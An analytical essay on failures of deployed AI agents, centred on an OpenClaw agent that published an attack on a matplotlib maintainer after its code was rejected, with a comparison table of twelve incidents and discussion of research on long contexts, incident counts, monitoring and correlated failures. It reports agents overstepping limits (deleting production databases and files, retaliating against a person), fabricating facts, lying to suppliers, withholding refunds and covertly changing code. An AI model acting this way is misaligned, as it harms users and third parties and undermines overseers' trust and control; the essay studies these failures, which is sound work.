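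OpenClaw's default *SOUL.md* also encourages opinions, but it advises the agent to be careful with anything public and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. Neither caution appears in Rathbun's version. Shambaugh points out that Rathbun's file contains no jailbreak (a trick for getting a model past its safety training) and quotes the blogger Theahura, who calls the configuration "very tame". That is fair to the individual lines, but the agent had a blog and instructions to push back against people, without the default advice to ask first when in doubt.

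Both versions invite the agent to edit the file, so a change made in one session can affect every later one. Such a change may be harder to correct than a false note about a delivery, which an empty shelf can disprove. "Don't stand down" is an instruction, so no observation can show that it is false.

The operator says they don't know when that line or the one about free speech entered the file. They had connected the agent early on to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and suggest that it absorbed some of what it read there. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of the network, explains that an agent that has joined fetches instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carries them out, which includes reading the feed and sometimes posting. This would have exposed Rathbun to plenty of other agents' writing, but there is no public evidence that any of it changed the character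 file.

A person probably wrote at least two of the lines, because they contain mistakes that language models seldom make unprompted. The free-speech line misspells "amendment", and the line about being a God has "Your" for "You're". The line that best matches the attack, "Don't stand down", has no such mistake, so its spelling doesn't indicate who wrote it. Earlier versions of the file would show when each line was added. The operator's messages might also help, because the file included an instruction to tell the user about any change.

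### Did somebody order the attack?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack or saw it coming and approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The 75% includes two possibilities, that the operator wrote a combative file or that the agent gradually rewrote the file into a combative one. He thinks the truth is probably somewhere between those two.

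The activity record is strong evidence against the 5% case, because a person would have had to post for two and a half days with little or no sleep, and to research and write two long posts in a couple of hours. It is much weaker evidence about whether an operator ordered the attack. An operator could have typed "hit back at him" and done nothing more, and the record on GitHub would look the same.

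The operator's statement rambles, contains spelling mistakes and uses curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts use straight apostrophes and have many features typical of machine-written prose. Different writers probably produced them, but the writing style also doesn't show whose idea the attack was. The account name doesn't show this either, because the operator posted the statement on the agent's own blog.

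Moltbook's readers had already faced this problem. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that many of the most popular posts about the network were fake, and that a single post can give no sign of whether a bot wrote it or a person heavily shaped it. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that people posing as bots accounted for 54% of Moltbook's activity. The estimate is a reason to be suspicious of agents' posts in general, but it is a poor guide to this one because Rathbun was active regularly over a long period.

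The operator's denial is weak evidence by itself, because someone who had ordered the attack would also have reason to deny it. The unflattering details are better evidence that the denial is true, since a person inventing a cover story would probably have claimed to supervise the agent more carefully than "you respond, dont ask me" suggests. But someone who had ordered the attack might still find it more comfortable to admit to negligence than to harassment.

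In a later comment, the agent wrote that its operator had told it, only after the incident, to work things out with maintainers and not waste tokens on arguing. This is weak support for the operator's version, because the comment doesn't clearly distinguish the agent from the person who deployed it, and the operator recalls saying only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported the bad reaction.

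Other observers have been less willing to give odds. On the day of Shambaugh's first post, Willison called the agent "autonomous enough" to have answered the rejection with a link to its blog. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* describes the attack as "allegedly" written by the agent. In a comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), a reader, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog thought the attack was too unlike the agent's other posts and suspected that a person was role-playing through the agent.

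The agent most likely chose the attack itself, after its operator had repeatedly told it to handle such matters alone. Feenberg is right that the prompt is missing, but there can be other evidence. Shambaugh's estimate of a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own seems about right, and his 5% for a human impostor seems too high.

### Why it attacked, and why it apologised

The agent soon apologised. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* preserves the post, in which the agent admits that it "crossed a line" and promises to read projects' policies before contributing. The date in the post's web address is 11 February, the same day as the attack. The agent left the attack online, kept submitting code to other projects and kept blogging. Shambaugh reports no further attacks.

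One explanation is that the agent was pursuing a goal and tried to remove a person who stood in its way. *Two Hours of War* lists the closed request as "Obstacle encountered" and gives the next stage the heading "Counterattack". However, the agent wrote this afterwards as a work log, which also lists a mistyped web address among its "Obstacles". The attack was also a poor way to get code accepted. Appealing to matplotlib's other maintainers would have been a more obvious first move, but the agent listed that only as something to consider later.

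If the agent was pursuing a goal, we would expect it to apologise once the quarrel threatened its access to projects and then return to submitting code, and it did both. We would also expect it to attack again when another maintainer rejected its code, unless it had learned that attacks don't work. We don't know how many later rejections it met, so the absence of a second attack is weak evidence either way.

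The agent may instead have been imitating the angry posts that rejected contributors have written about maintainers for decades. Such posts are common online, and models learn from them. The character file described a brilliant programmer who doesn't back down, and the rejection gave that character a reason to be angry. This fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which models play characters. That account also helps to explain the shop agent's claim about wearing a blue blazer.

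If the agent was imitating, its tone should follow whatever it had just read, and the apology fits this well. Shambaugh had answered the agent politely in the code discussion, explaining that maintainers also have to consider review burden, trust and the health of the community. He said that a contributor who disagrees should ask for clarification. The apology repeats nearly all of this. An imitator would also go back to work without a grudge, since its timer kept starting new tasks. It might well leave the attack online, because writing an apology doesn't involve deleting anything.

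But the agent stood down within about a day, when its character file presumably still contained "Don't stand down". Either Shambaugh's reply influenced it more than the file did, or the operator's message about acting more professionally did. If that message came before the apology, the agent may just have been following instructions, which would be compatible with any explanation of the attack. Knowing when the message was sent would help to settle this, but the operator hasn't said.

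If a human was behind the attack, it is harder to predict what would have happened next. Someone who ordered it for fun would probably have escalated the quarrel, as Shambaugh argues, but they could also have become frightened and ordered an apology. In that case, the reaction in the code discussion must have frightened them, because the apology is dated the day before Shambaugh's first post. A frightened person would probably also have taken the attack down. It stayed up, which fits an inattentive operator better. The agent's continued activity doesn't help settle the question, because an OpenClaw agent keeps working on its timer whether or not its operator ordered the attack.

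Imitation therefore explains the most, but an imitating agent can still pursue a goal, and the character this one was playing wanted its code accepted. Role-play can also cause harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* proposes separating "real" from "roleplaying" agents by the causes and effects of what they write. By that standard the attack was real, because an actual rejection prompted it and Shambaugh spent hours that week defending his reputation.

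Researchers could test these explanations by rerunning the episode, since the code discussion and the character file are public. They would give several models the rejection many times, with Rathbun's file in some runs and OpenClaw's default in others. A third set of runs would add a one-line order to retaliate. If attacks were common with Rathbun's file and no order, there would be little reason to suspect that someone ordered the real one. If attacks were also rare with the default file, Rathbun's file would be the likely cause. A low rate in every set without an order would be harder to interpret, because so many people were running OpenClaw agents that even a rare response could have turned up somewhere.

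## What the cases have in common, and whether running time was the cause

One agent attacked Scott Shambaugh within about a day of a rejection, while Anthropic's shop agent had been trading for about 18 days when it claimed to be human. The table compares twelve failures from the deployments and simulations covered so far.

| Case | Length of run | When the failure began | Trigger | Type | Harm | How it ended | Record |
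|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shop: discounts and losses, 2025 | About a month | Not dated | Customers' requests | Over-compliance | $200 to $250 lost | Set-up changed | Developer's excerpts |
| Anthropic's shop: claim to be human, 2025 | About a month | After about 18 days | Unknown | Fabrication | Confused staff | By itself, in under two days | Developer's excerpts |
| Simulated shop: report to the FBI, 2025 | 18 simulated days | By message 190 of 1,076 | Late delivery | Fabrication | None outside the simulation | Never recovered | Log excerpts |
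| Happy Hour sale, 2025 | Not public | Not public | Offer to buy store credit | Over-compliance | $49,000 in store credit | A customer's question | Developer's excerpts |
| AI Village: contact list, 2025 | Months | In the first three months | Missing addresses | Fabrication | Eight hours' work per agent | After four days of searching | Public log |
| AI Village: "trapped" agent, 2025 | Months | Within two weeks of a new goal | Misplaced clicks | Fabrication | Lost working time | Staff stepped in; it relapsed | Public log |
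| AI Village: outreach emails, 2025 | Months | Mostly after five to ten emails | Need for endorsements | Fabrication | Dozens of emails delivered, most of them false | Staff banned them | Public log |
| Replit database, 2025 | Eight days | Day 4; deletion after day 8 | Database that looked empty, by the agent's account | Overreach, fabrication | Records missing for about a day | User restored them | User's posts, no full log |
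| Attack on a maintainer, 2026 | A week or more | Eight hours into a 59-hour stretch | Rejected code | Overreach | Damage to a reputation | Apology; later shut down | Public activity, no operator's logs |
| PocketOS database, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Mismatched credentials | Overreach | About 30 hours' disruption | Host restored the data | Two first-hand accounts, no log |
| Project files, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Test copy that wouldn't refresh | Overreach | 48,218 live files deleted | Script finished; agent reported it | One user's deleted post |
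| Stockholm café's orders, 2026 | Seven months so far | First week | Stocking a new kitchen | None of the three | Wasted stock | Staff correct single orders | Developer and press |

Nobody has published the run length for two of the most destructive cases, PocketOS and the project files, so the table can't show whether agents delete more data in long sessions than in short ones. Where the starting point is known, trouble mostly came early in the run. However, people often stop an agent that fails early and badly, which rules out a later failure in the same run.

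### Five explanations

One possible cause is a long or cluttered history. Anthropic says the claim to be human illustrates how unpredictable models are "in long-context settings". This explanation better fits the later overnight conversations between the shop's two agents, because each message expanded on earlier ones that were still in the prompt. But a long history can't explain the simulated agent's threats to its supplier, because that model stopped selling, on average, weeks before its memory filled.

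False beliefs kept in notes explain why the AI Village's contact list survived repeated corrections after four agents had each saved it, but not the loss of the project files, which a single script deleted. Notes also explain why a belief lasts better than they explain why it arises, since o3 kept inventing placeholders after the staff gave it fresh notes. At Andon Market, the saved attendance policy was correct, but the agent didn't look at it.

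Training to please people fits the Happy Hour sale and much else in the vending machine cases. In the second phase of Anthropic's shop, employees even persuaded the agent to end every message with a particular emoji. Anthropic compares the agent's business decisions to those of "a friend who just wants to be nice". The explanation doesn't fit the attack on Shambaugh, because the agent was trying to get something from him and insulted him. The agent could also be said to have been pleasing its operator, whose character file included an instruction not to stand down. But if any behaviour counts as pleasing somebody, the explanation no longer rules anything out, so it is more useful when limited to the person the agent is talking to.

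A misunderstanding of the situation fits more of the cases than any other explanation. The PocketOS agent later said it had thought it was deleting a test volume. Backlund and Petersson describe an agent running a simulated shop that had not understood how to stock its machine, blamed the poor sales on the location and began researching permits for a new location. The café agent had to find out for itself what kind of kitchen it had. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that its basic instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details and ask for any tools it lacked.

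Calling every mistake a wrong picture would describe the failures without explaining them. A wrong picture also doesn't explain every failure. One of the simulated agents that withheld refunds listed the unpaid refunds among its savings, so it knew what it was doing.

The PocketOS deletion fits the pattern of an agent having wider permissions than its task needed, because a token for managing web domains could also delete a disk. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the company's founder put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decisions. Replit's customer took a similar view. SaaStr's *Replits new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* calls the agent's direct access to the production database the biggest issue. The outreach emails don't fit the pattern, because an agent that promotes a website needs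 to send email, and the problem was the content of the emails.

These explanations are more compatible than they seem, because they apply to different stages of a failure or to different kinds of failure. In the deletions, the agents ran the commands because they misunderstood the situation, and their wide permissions determined how much was destroyed. In the AI Village, a made-up fact started the trouble and saved notes kept it going. Training to please mostly explains the bad bargains, in which the agent often had the relevant facts but gave in anyway.

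### Two meanings of running time

Running for a long time can change an agent. By day 30 its prompt contains summaries, old mistakes and half-finished arguments that weren't there on day 1, so it may respond differently to the same request. A longer run also gives the agent more chances to encounter an unusual situation, even if the agent hasn't changed.

Suppose a shop agent gets a strange request on 2% of days and mishandles half of them. Its chance of failure is then 1% a day, and over 30 days it is

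1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%.

The agent in this example has not deteriorated. Thirty separate agents that each worked for one day would produce just as many failures on average, and restarting a single agent with an empty history every morning would not help. If accumulated history were the cause, the 30 fresh agents would fail less often and the daily restart would help, at least until the agent forgot something it needed.

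None of the real deployments included this comparison. The PocketOS and project-file deletions seem to have been caused more by unusual situations than by long running times, because mismatched credentials or a folder of disguised links could have misled an agent in its first hour. The claim to be human could have had either kind of cause. It began about halfway through the 36 days that Anthropic's chart covers, but a single event with the same small chance of happening each day would also fall in the middle on average.

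Of the real cases, the outreach emails are the best evidence that accumulated history was the cause, because the task hardly changed from one email to the next while the history grew. But the agents may instead have run out of true things to say.

### The agent that played Pokémon

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) contains evidence for both meanings. A developer named Zhang connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to the Game Boy game Pokémon Blue and told it to finish the game. The scaffold summarised the agent's history every 100 turns and condensed the summaries every 1,000. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini reviewed the play and tried to point out mistakes.

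When the history grew well past 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans, although the model can accept more than a million tokens. Google calls this observation anecdotal and gives no counts. Getting stuck may have caused both the repetition and the long history. An agent that can't find its way out of a maze repeats its actions, and its history grows the longer it stays there.

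The report also describes "context poisoning", in which false statements about the game get into the agent's goals and summaries and take a long time to remove. In one case, the agent spent many hours looking for tea to give to a thirsty guard. The tea exists only in later remakes of the game, so the mistake came from the model's training rather than the length of the run, though the summaries probably prolonged it. In a second run, the model was instructed to play as a newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game, and it avoided several mistakes of this kind. The reviewing copy did not reliably help, and the report identifies it as one source of such fixations. Anthropic had a similar experience when it gave its shop agent a manager that ran on the same model.

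Google describes a different problem as "agent panic". When the agent's Pokémon were close to fainting, its reasoning kept returning to the need to heal them or escape, and seemed to get worse. It stopped using its pathfinding tool for whole stretches. The problem depends on events in the game, and low health can occur in the first hour as easily as in the hundredth. A longer run just contains more such moments. The dangerous parts of the game may also be harder, which would make the reasoning look worse even without panic. Loading the same saved position with healthy and with injured Pokémon, each time with an empty history, would separate the effect of low health from the effect of difficulty.

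A long running time also did not stop the agent from working steadily toward a goal. After losing to one opponent, it spent more than 24 hours training two Pokémon for a rematch, which it won.

### Experiments that vary the length

In 2026 several researchers varied the length of a job while holding the task fixed, which no deployment has done. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models a scripted job of investigating a software fault. Near the start, the script gave each model eight formatting rules, some requiring things, such as the incident number, and others forbidding things, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the script asked for a long report, and Gamage checked whether that one response followed the rules.

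Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. Across the models, failures rose with the amount of text in the prompt, while the number of turns made no measurable difference. In the two models Gamage tested with neutral filler, descriptions of cloud-computing tools caused more failures than filler of roughly the same length. One model, Gemma 4 31B, was almost unaffected, so the effect varies between models.

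Gamage scored a single response per run, so longer runs had no extra chances to fail, and the decline must come from the accumulated history. The decline also resembles what happened in Anthropic's shop, where the agent decided to stop offering discount codes but resumed within days. That decision was a prohibition, whereas the emoji that employees later asked the agent to use was a requirement. Anthropic doesn't say how long the agent kept using the emoji, and a ban on bullet points is very different from a ban on touching a live database. Repeating the rules restored compliance in Gamage's runs, but repeated orders did not stop the Replit agent, so distance from the instruction is unlikely to be the whole explanation in the Replit case.

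Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that the number of steps matters and the length of the text does not. Nine models carried out chains of dependent operations, such as updating account balances, in three versions. One kept the full history, another had the same number of steps but a shortened history, and the last put every operation into a single prompt. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by half with the shortened history. With the single prompt, the odds started lower and fell at about the same rate as with the full history.

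The two results are compatible because the experiments measure different things. In Mittal's tasks, a mistake at any step can spoil the final answer, so more steps would lower the success rate even if the agent never changed. The extra turns in Gamage's experiment are mostly requests to carry on.

Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising risk of error. But accuracy could fall even if the risk of a new error stayed the same, because an agent that gets one balance wrong will also get later balances wrong if it calculates them correctly from the bad figure. Mittal's projections to real work also need caution. They combine an average reliability of 0.61 per step with a predicted success rate of 42% after eight steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. Averaging easy and hard tasks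 together could explain the gap, in which case the average is of little use for predicting success on any particular job. The tasks were also artificial and the models old.

Other work supports the view that long histories make agents less reliable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites studies of web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% on short versions of a task to under 10% when the same task was part of a longer history. The necessary information was still in the context window, but the agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops, much like the Pokémon player. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which increases the amount of context in a controlled way, an agent had to find every product that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100 products, found no match and stopped, as if it had searched the whole catalogue. Such failures were rare when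 the context was short.

Cutting the history also causes problems, as Mittal's shortened version suggests. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work at a computer's command line, describes an accidental test of this. A faulty setting made 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary fail, and the scaffold kept only a short fragment of the history instead. The agents repeated work they had already finished, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Here the loss of memory made the runs longer, so a link between long runs and poor performance does not show which caused which.

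A long history can therefore make an agent perform worse, whether it stays in the prompt or the scaffold discards too much of it. Among the twelve cases, it probably contributed to the outreach emails, the contact list and the "trapped" agent. There is little reason to think a fresh agent would have done better with the deletions, the café's eggs or the simulated shop's misread delivery.

### Unwanted goals, zeal and confusion

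Shambaugh calls the attack on him a case of "misaligned AI behavior in the wild" and says the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code. Of all the cases, this one looks most like the deliberate pursuit of something nobody wanted. Confusion is a poor explanation, because the agent's main evidence was that Shambaugh had made a similar improvement himself, which was true. But the agent's operator had asked it to get code into scientific software, so it was pursuing an assigned goal by an unwelcome method. It also apologised within about a day, so the pursuit was brief.

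The longest departure from an assigned goal was in the AI Village, where Tekofsky reports that two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, neglected their goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets. This is better evidence than the attack of a tendency of the models' own, since they kept returning to spreadsheets after the staff assigned new goals. But Tekofsky does not describe the agents hiding the work or resisting correction, and GPT-5.2 has not shown the same habit. The behavior would also fit a model that falls back on work it can do easily.

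The strongest evidence of excessive zeal in pursuing an assigned goal comes from the simulated shops. Agents told to make money lied to suppliers and kept refunds they owed customers, and this dishonesty was profitable. Something similar happened in the AI Village's chess tournament, where the only checkmates came from agents that let the chess program Stockfish choose their moves. One could test whether a shop agent was overzealous or had a goal of its own by giving it a different objective, such as satisfying customers, and seeing whether it still withheld refunds.

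The project files are the clearest example of confusion because the agent reported the damage itself, which it would have had no reason to do if it had meant to get rid of the files.

None of the twelve cases shows an agent pursuing a harmful goal of its own for days or weeks. Missing logs make this less certain for the Replit and PocketOS deletions and the attack on Shambaugh, but the public evidence on the two deletions fits a mistake better than a plan.

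### How the agents recovered

Some agents recovered by themselves. The shop agent stopped claiming to be human after it noticed that it was 1 April, and one simulated shop agent resumed trading after it noticed the date on an email. The dates may be a coincidence, but in both cases the agent took in a fact from outside its own story. The Pokémon agent got stuck on a road that it could not walk out of because the scaffold pressed buttons too slowly. After four hours of failed attempts, it used a move that let it fly to another town. This recovery was more impressive because the trap does not exist in the ordinary game, so the model could not have learned the solution from players' guides.

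More often, a person supplied the missing fact. A customer asked whether the Happy Hour sale made financial sense, an employee mentioned the law on onion contracts, and the AI Village's staff showed the "trapped" agent that it was clicking in the wrong places. The staff's correction didn't last, and the agents searching for the contact list ignored the one they were given.

Other failures ended only when somebody stepped in, though the simulated agent that wrote to the FBI had nobody to stop it. The AI Village's staff banned unsolicited messages and eventually removed o3. The agent that attacked Shambaugh kept running until its operator shut it down. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator regarded the whole thing as a "social experiment".

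When an agent deletes data, whether a copy survives matters more than whether the agent recovers. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, records significant data loss. However, 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the founder and the hosting company have since said the data has been restored.

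Recovery without help is probably more common than these cases suggest, because people have little reason to write about an agent that corrects a mistake within minutes. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered after an error, but a chain of account balances offers few clues that an earlier figure was wrong, whereas a shop agent that has imagined a delivery can check the shelf and find it empty.

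## What a few incidents can show about rare situations across many agents

The twelve failures compared above involved a handful of agents, but people now run agents in enormous numbers. Users put an agent into far more situations than its developer can test before release, so behaviour too rare to appear in any test may appear somewhere every day. The cases somewhat support this inference, because several began with something a tester would hardly think of, such as a test folder full of disguised links to live files, but they don't show how often such failures happen.

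### What clean tests leave open

Suppose an agent fails badly in one run per million, and people start a billion runs a year. The expected number of failures is 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. A developer who tests the agent 10,000 times will almost certainly see none of them. The table gives the same calculation for other invented failure rates:

| True failure rate | Expected failures in a billion runs | Chance that 10,000 test runs show none |
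|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

Test runs with no failures put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 10,000 runs without a failure is (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the developer can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. But a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 300,000 failures in a billion runs. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

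The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use. A rare failure often needs both an unusual situation and a bad response to it. If the situation arises in one run in 100,000 and the agent mishandles it one time in ten, the failure rate is again one in a million. But if the tests never include that situation, even a billion clean runs would not show how often the agent mishandles it. A tester who knows about the situation can set it up, and 30 attempts would have a 96% chance of producing the failure at least once.

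A single incident is most useful for deciding which situation to build in a test, though it can't establish a failure rate. Testers can also look for bad situations before a user runs into one. In high-stakes simulations, Anthropic found agents that covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later results. A search designed to find failures will find more of them than ordinary use would, so its results don't establish a rate for ordinary use either.

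### Why the cases give no rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail, and nobody has published the number of chances for the deployments described here. One deleted database would be alarming if Replit's agent had worked on a thousand projects like Jason Lemkin's that month, but it would be part of a very good record if the agent had worked on ten million.

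The number of failures is uncertain too, because people report strange failures more readily than dull ones. Imagine that shop agents give 10,000 unnecessary refunds and claim to be human ten times. If people publicise one refund in 5,000 and half of the claims to be human, the public hears about two refunds and five claims to be human, even though the refunds were a thousand times more common. But a company that loses money to its own agent may keep quiet out of embarrassment, so it is hard to say whether the public record makes agents look worse or better than they are.

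Some customers were also trying to make the agents fail, so the shop agent's losses at Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal are a poor guide to what such an agent would lose at a business whose customers only want to buy a drink.

Relying on a single witness is a particular problem for rare events. If a failure happens once in a million runs, a few mistaken reports could outnumber the true ones, whereas they would hardly affect the count of a common failure. The only evidence for the loss of 48,218 project files is one developer's deleted post, and the Swedish television season became a story about an AI agent without good evidence that one was involved.

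A well-documented case shows that a behaviour can happen outside a test. The AI Village's count of 64 stated fabrications in 109,000 summaries also gives a rate, but only for one small group of agents in one unusual project.

### Attempts to count incidents

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from all kinds of AI, mostly from the news, so its total can't be used to count incidents involving agents. Its newest entry in September 2026, for example, concerned a former police officer who had used a licence-plate reader to track a woman. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new entries from May to July, compared with 109 in the roundup for the previous three months. The increase doesn't show that harm became more common. Many entries describe older events, and one large group comes from Kosovo because Atherton had gone back through local coverage there. Atherton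 warns against treating such clusters as measures of frequency.

Only 11 of the 148 entries are in the group covering agents, and at least five of those are about people using or tricking an AI system on purpose. In one entry that does involve overreach, an OpenClaw agent used by Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reportedly tried to delete her emails despite commands to stop. The database dates the incident to February, but the entry was added with the May-to-July batch.

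Other trackers have similar limits. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports, so it misses any incident the database missed. The OECD's monitor, which is based on news articles, lists about 17,629 incidents and hazards, including a spy chief's warning about AI. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this could mean only that there is more AI news.

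METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is closer to the subject, since it covers only agents that deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of its 44 incidents, METR picked 18 from its own evaluations, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the most interesting cases. Companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes more than how badly its agents behave, so ranking companies by this list would penalise disclosure. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

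### The 698 incidents

The most ambitious count is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. It collected about 3.4 million posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception, disobedience or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model reduced these to 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored each of those from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents with a score of at least 5.

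Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals that the developer or user doesn't share. "Related behaviour" is much broader and includes openly disobeying an instruction. In one incident, an agent was asked to start Claude Opus, failed, and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. In another, the chatbot Grok told a user for months that suggested edits to its encyclopedia were in an internal review queue that didn't exist. The attack on Scott Shambaugh received an 8, the highest score in the collection.

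Most of the incidents are weaker than that. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which the scoring guide allows when the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the report has credibility problems. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that many could be ordinary errors, and that the worst harms are hard to attribute to strategic scheming. The columnist Bordoloi objects more bluntly that the report relies on its language more than on its data. That is a fair criticism of the word "scheming" in the title, but a less fair one of the report's text, which includes most of the necessary qualifications.

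The scoring is difficult to check at this scale. The researchers compared Opus 4.6 with two human reviewers on 52 posts, and the model agreed with the reviewers' consensus slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other. But if the model wrongly passed one post in 500, it would add about 370 false reports, and a check of 52 posts would probably miss the problem. The researchers also focused their own reading on high scores and behaviours of special interest, so the many incidents with a score of 5 depend heavily on the model's judgement.

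The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. A constant error rate can't explain this, because the number of posts reaching the second model grew only by a factor of 1.7. The rise could still have causes other than a change in the agents' conduct. OpenClaw and several stronger coding models appeared during those months, and people may also have become better at recognising and posting such behaviour. If the number of agent runs grew tenfold, the rate of incidents per run would have fallen by about half. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they don't know the number of runs.

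Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the centre's Loss of Control Observatory, which continues the count, recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June. July was roughly level with the month to 12 March and June was well below it, so the count has not risen steadily. In one recent case, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place. Most incidents caused no significant harm, although the observatory says a growing share involve severe deception or misalignment.

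Developers that monitor their own agents can supply the total number of runs, which these counts lack, because their logs include the uneventful runs. However, a failure rate based on monitoring depends on the monitor's accuracy. Suppose 1,000 runs in a billion contain a serious failure, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags one harmless run in 1,000. It would raise about a million false alarms along with 900 true ones. Counting every alarm as a failure would overstate the rate about a thousandfold, and someone who read 1,000 alarms at random would expect to find about one real failure. A useful figure needs a definition of failure, the number of runs and an estimate of what the monitor misses.

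### When many copies make the same mistake

The arithmetic so far has treated each run as independent, but copies of one model are not independent in the way that different people are. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) demonstrates this with several experiments. In one, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time. Each could choose any name for its branch, a separate line of work in a shared code project, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

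Matching titles are harmless, but agents' tendency to make the same choice can also overload a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. One agent doing this would be a nuisance, but when most agents do it, hardly any of their work gets done.

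In a correlated failure, many copies of an agent fail together because they respond alike to similar conditions. Suppose each of a million agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about 100 fail each day, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. If they all respond to the same rare trigger, all million fail together about once every 27 years, and none fail on other days. Both cases average 100 failures a day, but the second group has a 96% chance of going a year without any, so a year without failures would be weak evidence that the agents are safe.

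Similar behaviour also makes tests less informative. If a developer spreads 10,000 test runs over 50 situations, and every copy responds identically within each situation, the developer has in effect run 50 tests. If there are no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 6% of situations, instead of 3 in 10,000 runs. Adding new situations would improve the test much more than repeating the same ones.

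Real agents are somewhere between these extremes. Twelve of the 30 agents did not choose the popular branch name, and repeated runs of simulated shops ended very differently even with the same model and starting money. Both results would fit if copies act similarly at first and then behave less alike as their histories grow. In that case, correlated failures are most likely when many agents encounter the same situation early in a task. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

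Adding more agents as checkers may not solve the problem. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options after a discussion. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were divided among them. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The groups tended to settle on the option that the shared facts favoured, even when one member had a good reason to object.

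### Danger without a lasting hidden goal

Many accounts of catastrophic risk from AI describe a system that keeps one harmful goal in every situation and hides it until it can act. The comparison of goal pursuit and confusion found nothing like that in the twelve cases. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that this is less reassuring than it sounds. A particular context may make an agent misbehave even though it behaves well everywhere else. Other copies of the model are then likely to respond in the same way, so if many of them meet that context, they may all misbehave at about the same time, without any copy needing a plan that outlasts its task.

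This could happen in two ways. The agents may influence one another, as when an idea passes from one agent's messages into the next agent's prompt. Or they may share an environment, such as a company's code or a popular website, that contains something that triggers the behaviour, even if they never communicate. Anderson therefore objects to safety arguments that rely on current models having no coherent goal across contexts. Many copies could still fail suddenly even if that premise is true. Anderson also recommends monitors from a different model family, since a monitor running on the same model might respond to the trigger as the agents do.

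The argument draws on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the incident happened in an internal test without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production. Anderson calls some of the conclusions somewhat speculative. The cause of a failure also matters, because some causes would affect nearly every copy and others only a few.

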